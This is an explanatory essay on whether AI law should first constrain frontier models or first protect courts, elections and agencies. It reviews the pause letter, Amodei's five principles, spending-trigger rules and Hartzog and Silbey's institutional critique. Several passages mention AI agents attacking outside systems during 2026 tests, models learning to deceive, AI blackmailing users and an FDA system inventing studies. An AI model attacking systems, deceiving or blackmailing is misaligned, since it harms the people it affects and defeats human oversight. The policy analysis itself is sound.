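# Should AI regulation protect societal norms and institutions first, or constrain frontier models first?

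## What is being chosen between

AI regulation governs how companies build artificial intelligence and how people, firms and governments use it. Lawmakers who want more of it disagree about where to start. A legislature with time for only one AI bill before its session ends might have to choose between two drafts, each with serious supporters. One would make developers test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities before release. The other would limit AI in elections, courts and public benefits. It would ban faked recordings of candidates, let defendants inspect any risk score that a judge sees, and require an official to sign off before software cuts someone's allowance.

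A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The UK Government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed, describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because this definition refers to "today's" models, the category changes over time, and GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in early 2023, no longer belongs to it. Lawmakers who need a fixed threshold often use the amount of computation used to train a model.

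A society governs itself through *norms*, which are shared expectations, and *institutions*, such as courts, elections, the press, universities and public agencies. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of sudden harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, the failure of vital infrastructure or loss of human control over AI.

These categories overlap more than the two draft bills suggest. *Annex A*, Read's supplement to a policy brief on AI and democracy, lists four sources of catastrophe that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, distinguishes: malicious use, races between developers, failures inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. Malicious use includes bioweapons, but also persuasive propaganda, and censorship and mass surveillance that help concentrate power. Anyone worried about democratic institutions would also worry about propaganda, censorship and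 surveillance.

Lawmakers can choose among four positions. The *frontier-first view* is that law should first constrain the developers of frontier models, to prevent catastrophe. The *institutions-first view* is that it should first protect rights, democracy and public institutions from the uses and owners of AI. The *resilience view* is that law should mainly strengthen society's defences rather than restrict models. The *joint view* is that the first two aims depend on each other and should not be ranked.

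### How the dispute arose

The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter, which eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The pause got the attention, but the letter also asked for watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm that AI causes, and well-funded institutions to cope with the disruption AI would bring, "especially to democracy".

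The letter's notes first cite *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the hazards of ever larger language models. Its authors did not welcome the citation. In a reply that the Distributed AI Research Institute published on 31 March (DAIR, 2023), they wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from people and corporations that deploy automated systems. They accused the letter of ignoring three of these harms: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The charge holds for labour and data, which the letter does not mention, but it goes too far on synthetic media, because the letter called for watermarks and they endorsed that call. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2021 paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter "asserts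 a set of priorities" and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

Two months later, a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The press release also called it "crucial" to address the harms that people already suffer, but the widely quoted statement did not mention them.

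In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). More than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade union confederations and Amnesty International, had already objected. The Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* called the summit a "missed opportunity" that marginalised the communities and workers AI affects most.

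The Declaration was an attempt to satisfy both sides. It described fairness, privacy, bias and human rights as critically important, then set an agenda for joint work on frontier risk. On the summit's first day, the American vice president argued in a speech at the US embassy in London that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and institutions. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) described a pensioner who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" The next day, ten governments and the European Union discussed safety tests with Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies, according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China had endorsed the Declaration but is not listed among the participants.

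The dispute resumed in September 2026. AI agents had by then attacked outside systems during tests, and NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development, with support from the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX. Critics responded within days. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that the laboratories' finances could explain the call for a slowdown better than safety concerns could, and asked why anyone should panic when existing laws would be enough. Harris had made a milder point about existing laws in 2023, noting that privacy and consumer protection laws already bind AI companies, but she also wanted new legislation.

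Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, conceded far more to Amodei. He agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and he called the present contest between a few unrestrained companies a recipe for the worst outcomes. But he rejected letting the industry police itself. A month later Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied to more cynical critics, who saw the executives' warnings as hype, as a distraction from nearer harms, or as a bid for *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape regulation to their own advantage. He pointed out that the executives had given the same warnings before they had AI companies. That is good evidence that they are sincere, but it doesn't answer Karpf's objection, because a sincere executive can still be the wrong person to set the pace.

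### Four questions in one

By the autumn, The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* described an argument that had grown from a dispute between two camps into several overlapping questions. A lawmaker with one bill to pass has to answer at least four: which harm matters most, when it arrives, what the rule applies to, and who decides. People tend to infer the other answers from the first, often wrongly.

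Which harm matters most is partly a question of fact. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces much of the disagreement to the likelihood of AI agents that nobody can control. One side expects such agents eventually if the technology keeps developing, while the other thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Even people who agreed on the odds could disagree about how to weigh the harm. Some give extra weight to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Others add up harm across everyone, including future generations, so a small chance of an enormous loss looks decisive to them. Joelle Pineau, then a senior AI researcher at Meta, objected to this reasoning. In a remark that Read quotes, she warned that once someone treats one outcome as infinitely bad, nobody can rationally discuss the others.

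Bristow and colleagues reject the usual view that institutional harm is happening now and catastrophe will come later. They argue that "near term" is a poor label for bias and discrimination, which will persist for the foreseeable future, and that failures of control could do significant harm within a decade, if they have not already. The 2026 attacks support the second point because, though far from catastrophic, they were present-day failures of frontier systems. Institutional harm could also develop slowly, as it would if public trust in courts wore away over twenty years without any single event that would prompt a hearing.

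Lawmakers can design a rule to apply to a model, a use or a company. *Model-based rules* apply because of a model's properties, whatever anyone does with it, as with the 2023 letter's line at GPT-4. *Use-based rules* apply because of what a system is for. For example, a law could forbid police to arrest someone on a facial recognition match alone. *Entity-based rules* apply because of the size and activity of the company that develops the AI. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists several ideas for the next US Congress, including a federal charter for AI firms like the one that banks hold. Such a charter would bind a firm across everything it builds.

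Regulating any of these targets can address more than one kind of harm. DAIR complained about present harm but asked for a model-based rule that would require developers to document and disclose their training data and model architectures. A rule on models makes sense because a flaw in the training data can pass into every product built on the model, including uses that no legislator thought to list. Commitments about use can also address catastrophic risk. Harris announced that 30 countries had joined an American commitment on the responsible use of military AI, and the Center for AI Safety lists automated warfare as a route to catastrophe.

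Each target also leaves a gap. Mitchell objected that nobody could tell what "more powerful than GPT4" meant, and any model-based rule needs a clear measure of which models it covers. Use-based rules can miss harm that occurs before a product has any users. The agents of 2026 attacked outside systems during testing, when a law about courts, elections and benefits would not have applied. A rule for large companies may not cover a small company with a dangerous model.

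On the last question, who decides, some people who otherwise disagree find common ground. The pause letter said society must not leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". DAIR objected to the letter but quoted that phrase with approval, and added that the decisions should not be left to academics either, most of whom it considered financially dependent on Silicon Valley. It wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as gig workers, artists and migrants at automated borders. Karpf's position shows that someone can also share an AI laboratory's fear of catastrophe and still deny the laboratory any authority over the remedy.

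### What it means to put one aim first

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to abandon either aim. Prioritising one means giving it first claim on scarce resources, and the US Congress at the end of 2026 shows which resources are scarce.

The two aims compete most obviously for legislative time. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate after the November midterms, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and they plan a wave of AI bills for January 2027 (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026). Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto what passes. According to the National Law Review, many proposals may therefore not become law before the 2028 elections, and bills without broad support will have to be attached to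 must-pass spending or defence legislation. That legislation has room for few additions, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists data centres, frontier safety, cybersecurity, workers' welfare, civil rights and national security among the subjects competing for a place. On 9 November the Senate voted on infrastructure permits and the energy costs of data centres, which serves neither aim.

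Democrats already disagree about which should come first. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI development at the top of the agenda on the first day. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has called for guardrails on how and for what purposes people deploy AI, but he also wants an independent technical agency with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, so his position is not purely use-based. A bill's fate can also depend on whether a commerce, judiciary or specialist committee hears it first. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming chairs are lobbying against a select panel on AI because it would cut into their jurisdictions.

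Enforcing a law takes far more money and staff than passing it. Arnold and Toner (2024) found in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that even the lead agencies for President Biden's 2023 order on AI were typically underfunded and short of staff who understood the technology. Enforcing the two draft bills would require some of the same scarce experts. An engineer who spends the year testing whether a model can break into a power grid can't spend it checking the software that decides benefit claims, although better measurement methods would help with both jobs.

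Political support is harder to measure. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in how they voted. Because the question combined the two, it is little guide to which harm voters want Congress to tackle first. Support can also be lost. Arnold and Toner argued in 2024 that the feud between the two camps was giving industry lobbyists an opening, when dozens of AI bills had stalled in Congress. The companies' preferred alternative has since advanced without legislation. In September 2026, six technology executives signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

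Finally, a federal law in the United States can displace state laws, which is called *preemption*. If Congress sets a ceiling, states may not impose stricter rules, and a broadly worded ceiling in a frontier safety bill could remove state protections for job applicants or voters that the bill never discusses. If Congress sets a floor, stricter state laws survive. According to the National Law Review, Democratic proposals generally set a floor. One of them is Representative Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, the new version would displace only state AI laws weaker than its own rules, and would add audits for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes.

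## The case for constraining frontier models first

People who want a frontier law first usually argue that frontier models could cause some permanent harm, which courts can't be relied on to prevent because they act after the event. They add that frontier models are convenient to regulate because only a few companies build them. They also argue that because those companies compete, none will slow down for long unless a law makes its rivals slow down too.

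### The argument step by step

Nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread, or a model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model) once a thief has copied them. By contrast, an agency that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits can restore them with back pay, although the person may have lost a home in the meantime. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He is well informed but has a stake in the matter, and he does not show how he reached those dates. People could also rebuild after such an attack, so it is a better example of speed and scale than of permanence.

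The usual legal remedy for a dangerous product is a lawsuit, and the prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to prevent accidents. That incentive stops growing once the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay. A firm worth $1 trillion loses the same $1 trillion whether it causes $1 trillion of damage or $50 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent the additional damage. Amodei outlines legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, he says AI companies should stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but denies that liability alone can ensure safety. Lawsuits would still be useful for the many frontier accidents that wouldn't come close to bankrupting anyone.

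Regulating frontier developers is practical because there are few of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten American firms that build frontier systems, which cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. A regulator could station staff at every firm. They contrast this with HB 1709, a bill Texas lawmakers considered in 2025, which would have covered developers, distributors and business users of AI in fields such as hiring, banking, insurance and healthcare. On their reading, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advert. But HB 1709 was unusually broad, and a rule limited to software that decides benefit claims would cover far fewer parties.

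In July 2026, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Two companies have since done so, which makes the evidence mixed. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. It later cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

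The pressure is clearer in the gap between what Amodei proposes and what Anthropic has done. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to help build the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Competition may prevent a longer wait, or Anthropic may not want one. Either explanation supports a binding law over a promise.

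A national law would end the race only among companies in one country. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence, signed the employees' statement with the comment that the effort works only if it is international. Amodei's answer depends on the American lead. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reports his estimate that American laboratories are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He would protect that lead with export controls on chips and limits on Chinese access to data centres, and use some of the time it provides to work on safety. If the lead is smaller than he thinks, his reasoning supports only a shorter delay.

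### A worked example

Supporters of constraining frontier models first often appeal to *expected loss*, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.

Suppose that, without new laws, AI in courts, elections and benefits offices is certain to cause 5,000 units of harm over ten years. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a frontier AI catastrophe in that period, which would cause 1,000,000 units of harm. The expected harm from catastrophe is 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 units, twice the institutional harm. If lawmakers compared only expected harm, they would constrain frontier models first.

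But lawmakers have to choose between laws, and a law removes only part of a harm. Say that each law takes 100 staff-years to write and enforce. The institutions law would prevent 40% of the institutional harm. That is 2,000 units, or 20 per staff-year. The frontier law would cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%. That is 1,000 units of expected loss, or 10 per staff-year. Lawmakers should now start with the institutions law, although it addresses the smaller harm. The general rule is:

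benefit per unit of effort = (probability × loss × share of the risk that the law removes) ÷ effort

The answer changes with the probability, and with the effort that the frontier law requires:

| Assumed chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Loss the frontier law prevents | Prevented per staff-year, if the law takes 100 staff-years | Prevented per staff-year, if it takes 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
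| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 4 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 40 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 200 |

The frontier law should come first only if it achieves more than the institutions law's 20 units per staff-year. If both laws take the same effort, that requires a chance of catastrophe above 2%. If inspectors have only a handful of companies to visit and the frontier law takes 25 staff-years, the break-even point falls to 0.5%, which is why the small number of developers matters so much to the argument. Even then, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% should start with the institutions law.

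The share of the risk that a law removes matters as much as the probability of catastrophe, but people argue about it far less. If developers could satisfy the frontier law with paperwork alone, that share would be close to zero, and a larger catastrophe would hardly improve the case for the law. If lawmakers treated the loss as infinite, any law that reduced the risk at all would have infinite value, and they could not compare a good frontier law with a bad one. This is a version of the objection that Pineau raised.

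Timing can also change which law should come first. If both harms are spread evenly over the ten years, either law loses a tenth of its benefit when delayed by a year, so the order stays the same. Urgency favours the frontier law only if most of the catastrophic risk falls in the next few years, or if governments could repair much of the institutional harm afterwards. Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months is therefore important to his case, but it is hard to check.

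### From release rules to speed limits

The best-known early proposal was *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is deployed, and that it is hard to stop its abilities from spreading. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and enforcement powers that could include licences. The standards they suggested would mainly require developers to assess a model's risks before release, submit to outside scrutiny, and monitor the model afterwards.

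Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from June 2026, keeps much of this. It would require developers to publish test results, safety plans and regular risk reports. According to The Decoder, the requirements include a risk report at least every six months, notice of serious security incidents within 15 days, and an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the company. The government could also block risky models.

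The employees' statement in July was about the companies' use of AI to automate AI research, which happens before release. The signatories asked for less than the title suggests. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down in case society needs them, not a slowdown now. This helps explain why Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind could all sign.

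By September Amodei wanted the slowdown itself. He still thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He says he changed his position because AI has sped up its own development since about the summer and because the Hugging Face attack alarmed him. He believes an extra year or two of research on *alignment*, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democratic governments and companies agree on limits and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

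The November essay turned these ideas into five principles for a law, which would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI describes them in detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model each time they began to train it or use it internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
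3. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, on the model of bank supervision.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance later frontier models. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
5. Regulators would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he names no thresholds.

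The second and fourth principles cover much more than a model's release. A company could keep a dangerous model to itself and still break this law, for instance by immediately using the model to develop its successor.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a much stricter bill in September. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

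### Where the proposals disagree

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Sanders replied that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Mowshowitz points out in thezvi that the worry about authoritarian states counts against an American pause that China ignores, and that Amodei never says whether he would want a pause that bound everyone. If he would not, his case against a pause rests on his other two reasons. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of why he believes companies can build powerful AI safely.

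In *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, propose a different kind of ceiling, one on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. It could rise as safeguards improve, unlike the permanent Sanders–Casar ceiling. They argue, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. Amodei's principles contain no such ceiling, so a company could keep building more capable models as long as safety kept up.

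Amodei and OpenAI also differ on enforcement. Amodei wants mandatory rules like those for aviation and medicines. InfoCom notes that OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce its limits and what role governments would have. This is a serious gap because, without enforcement, the limits depend on voluntary restraint, which OpenAI itself says competition discourages.

Some safety researchers think Amodei's rules are too weak. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, told TechCrunch that the proposed waiting periods would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Simple arithmetic supports him. If each generation of models helps to build the next, a 90-day wait would still allow about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Developers can't currently work that fast, so the wait would limit future acceleration more than it would slow current development. To slow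 development further, a regulator would have to use its power to extend the wait.

Common Dreams also reports a more fundamental objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who argue that approving models case by case will fail because nobody knows how to determine a model's future dangers reliably. In their view, companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. In the worked example, this would mean that the law removes almost none of the risk. A ban would not require regulators to judge each model's safety, but they would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligent. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI likes many of the five principles but, given Anthropic's lobbying record, doubts that the company will support a bill containing them.

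### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should bring a company under a frontier law, a narrower question than whether such a law should come first. Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They leave aside narrow software, such as systems that process insurance claims, and argue that a frontier law should cover large developers, whatever models they build.

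Their main example of a model-based rule is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1, which performed better because it spent longer working through a problem before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold but could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, so training computation had become a poor guide to what a model could do.

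The computation used to train a model is hard to count. A law that sets a threshold would have to say whether to include failed training runs, learning after release, and the computation other models used to generate the training text. As computing gets cheaper, many ordinary models would also pass a fixed threshold. If the law instead covered models with specific dangerous abilities, developers would have an incentive not to look for those abilities, so that they could stay outside the law.

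Some risks do not come from any single model. A foreign government could steal a developer's algorithms, or an employee could sabotage its safety systems. A company might also own a highly capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and the danger would come from combining the two.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider use-based rules no better for this purpose. A model can develop a tendency to deceive during training, and a bank or hospital that later uses the model has little chance of detecting that tendency. Placing duties on users also makes little sense if the AI system might blackmail them.

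Their sample text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on research and development towards broadly capable AI. The law could then apply to everything the company does, including its security and vetting of staff. They compare this with how American law treats drugs and banks. Regulators approve drugs one product at a time, since a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. The comparison with banks suits a company that runs its models on its own servers and changes them often, but is weaker for a company that publishes its weights, because it cannot change the copies that others have downloaded.

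A developer might try to stay under the $1 billion trigger by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that corporate and banking law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few firms involved. But if dangerous models become cheap, a company that spent only $50 million might build a system that helps people make biological weapons, and the trigger would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this, and suggest massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure, which is close to the resilience view.

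### Are the terms too vague to legislate?

A spending trigger largely resolves the objection that "frontier" cannot be defined precisely enough for a statute, though a sceptical lawmaker could object to "recursive self-improvement" on the same grounds. The law would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on a described kind of research, which auditors can check, so it would not have to specify which models are the most advanced. Nor would it have to define a new model, because under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach a company would report at regular intervals on any major new capability in anything it trains, stores or deploys, and would disclose major decisions in between.

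Amodei's principles lose some of this advantage because several depend on whether a model is "new" or much more capable. A company could make a series of small upgrades and argue that none of them qualified. Regular reports would solve this for risk assessments, but a waiting period needs a definite model and start date.

"Recursive self-improvement" ranges from programmers using an AI assistant to a system that builds its successor with no human involvement. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* quotes Amodei's description of the waiting period as a promising way to draw a principled line between these extremes. The waiting period would appeal to legislators because an inspector could use a company's records to check when the wait began and whether anyone used the model for capabilities research before it ended, without having to judge how much human involvement is enough. The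 exemption for safety work would cause more disputes, because a tool that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning can make the next model both safer and more capable.

The objection is strongest against capability thresholds. OpenAI suggests basing them partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A threshold based on perplexity alone could therefore fail in the same way as SB 1047's, by overlooking a model like o1. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. The proposed ban has a similar difficulty, since no one can enforce a limit on "superintelligence" without a test for it.

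Lawmakers could still enact the spending trigger, the reporting duties and a waiting period now, and leave an agency to set thresholds later. Any threshold that blocks a model would give its developer a reason to measure badly, an incentive Ball and Ramakrishnan warned about. Evaluators inside the company could counter this if they had enough access. Mowshowitz reports in thezvi that the laboratories have so far not granted full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

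## The case for protecting norms and institutions first

People who want the law to protect institutions first argue that AI is already harming the bodies through which a society governs itself, and that the damage builds up. They argue that weaker institutions would leave society less able to control every other danger, including frontier models. For example, if an AI company refuses to give evaluators access, someone outside the company has to make it do so. That could be a regulator, a judge, a congressional committee or a reporter with a source on the staff.

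### From present harm to weaker oversight

Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2026) collect cases of present harm in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. A Dutch welfare system falsely accused 30,000 parents of fraud and left them without recourse. Employees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have reported that Elsa, an AI system the agency uses in part of its approval process, makes up studies. The FDA case should also worry supporters of frontier rules, because Amodei and El-Sayed treat drug regulation as a model for AI. These cases show that the harm is real but not how common it is.

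Back pay can repair some of this harm, but only if someone recognises the mistake, and an office that leaves its judgements to software may stop training people to do that. If it loses 5% of its experienced staff each year and trains no replacements, about 60% of them will remain after ten years (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), though no single year's loss would look like a crisis.

Institutions also help prevent catastrophe by catching errors made by others. Hartzog and Silbey recall Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not telling his superiors that the early-warning system had detected American missiles. The warning was a system error, and an automatic relay would have passed it on. Institutions can also investigate after the event. After the attacks by AI agents in 2026, Toh (2026) urged the government, in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, to examine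 the systemic failures to inform regulation. Toh writes for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University.

Weak institutions are already a problem for frontier policy. According to the Brennan Center, three agencies share responsibility for the classified tests of advanced models that President Trump ordered in June 2026. One is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, considers too weak to offer any meaningful defence against AI-assisted attacks. But AI did not cause this weakness, so a law limiting AI in courts or benefits offices would not have prevented it.

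In the earlier worked example, if a depleted agency enforced the frontier law half as well, the law would prevent 500 units of expected harm instead of 1,000. Keeping the agency strong would therefore prevent another 500 units. Lawmakers could count that benefit toward an institutions law only if the law strengthened the agency that tests frontier models, for example by paying for technical staff.

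### How AI could wear down an institution

Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" for the shared rules and values of a field such as law or medicine, and "organisation" for the courts and hospitals that put them into practice. Their argument relies on *affordances*, the properties of an object that suggest how to use it, such as the shape of a mug, which suggests lifting it. They think the design of AI systems encourages people to hand over skilled work, automate choices and deal with machines instead of each other. They use "AI" broadly, to include chatbots, facial recognition, content moderation and other software that predicts or decides.

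Their main example for the rule of law is an imaginary tax notice. The US tax agency tells someone she owes $100,000 in back taxes and that it will place claims on her home and earnings until she pays. When she objects, officials reply that a new AI system found the debt. They don't know exactly how, but they assume the system is unbiased and makes no calculation errors.

The damage to expertise would start inside the agency. Auditors learn to recognise a wrong assessment by working through many returns, and they pass this skill on to newer colleagues. If the software does this work well, the agency has less reason to employ and train auditors, while if it does the work badly, the remaining auditors spend their time correcting its errors, provided they still know enough to notice them. Hartzog and Silbey conclude that the institution is worse off in both cases.

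The agency would also lose a chance to reconsider its rules, because an official who had to justify the $100,000 might discover that a rule was unclear or unfair and ask for a change. Since nobody can state the rule the software applied, the taxpayer can't dispute it, and others in her position can't predict whether they will get the same bill. Hartzog and Silbey call such a demand illegitimate. They add that some legal categories, such as whether a convicted person "takes responsibility", need human judgement and an explanation that statistics can't supply.

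Isolation is harder to see in a tax office. Taxpayers would meet fewer officials, and officials would argue less with each other. Hartzog and Silbey believe people need such arguments to live with rules and colleagues they dislike. Some of their evidence comes from a survey of workers who had received poor AI-generated material from colleagues. Of these workers, 42% came to see the sender as less trustworthy, but that may only show that people resent sloppy work.

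### AI itself or careless adoption?

Hartzog and Silbey say that AI will substantially harm institutions "even in its most optimal deployments". Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, reports their view that most of the damage occurs when AI works exactly as intended. Yet Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) quotes a closing warning from their paper about "ubiquitous and indiscreet deployment" without rules. Legislators should keep AI out of courts and tax offices altogether if every use does harm, but they can set conditions if the harm comes from careless use.

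The tax example mostly supports conditions on how agencies use software, because the agency's way of using it caused the lack of explanation. Suppose the agency used the same software only to choose which returns to audit, and an auditor then calculated the debt and showed the working. The taxpayer could dispute the auditor's reasons, and a court could review them.

Loss of skill is more plausibly a harm from AI itself, because it could happen even if every output were correct. Auditors who see only the returns that software selects may get worse at noticing what it misses. However, the evidence for lasting damage is thin. Hartzog and Silbey cite a 2025 survey in which knowledge workers said they put less effort into critical thinking, and describe long-term overreliance as a potential result. An agency could also protect its auditors' skills by having them work through a random sample of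 returns without the software.

Hartzog and Silbey discuss safeguards proposed by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, under which public bodies would keep humans clearly accountable, make sure staff can verify what the software does, and avoid using AI where it would damage the body's legitimacy. They reply that people under pressure to save money or finish quickly will not resist shortcuts for long. This is plausible, and a good reason to prefer binding rules to guidelines. But it is a claim about budgets and human nature, and it implies only that institutions usually adopt AI carelessly.

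Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University's law school, has a different complaint. In a reply whose abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he suspects Hartzog and Silbey of comparing AI with institutions as they ought to be, rather than as they are. Someone who can't afford a lawyer might have to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that Suffolk is an enthusiastic adopter of AI and that Perlman used the AI model Claude to draft his reply, but neither fact invalidates Perlman's objection.

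Horwitz finds the question somewhat beside the point, because he values the article for its attention to the norms that hold an institution together. But he questions whether AI started the decay. He describes how reporters at the *New York Times* revolted against the editor of its separate opinion section in 2020, and how the publisher gave in. To him, this shows that commitment to institutional roles was fading before generative AI arrived, so AI may only be speeding up an existing decline. In that case, rules on AI could slow the decline but not reverse it.

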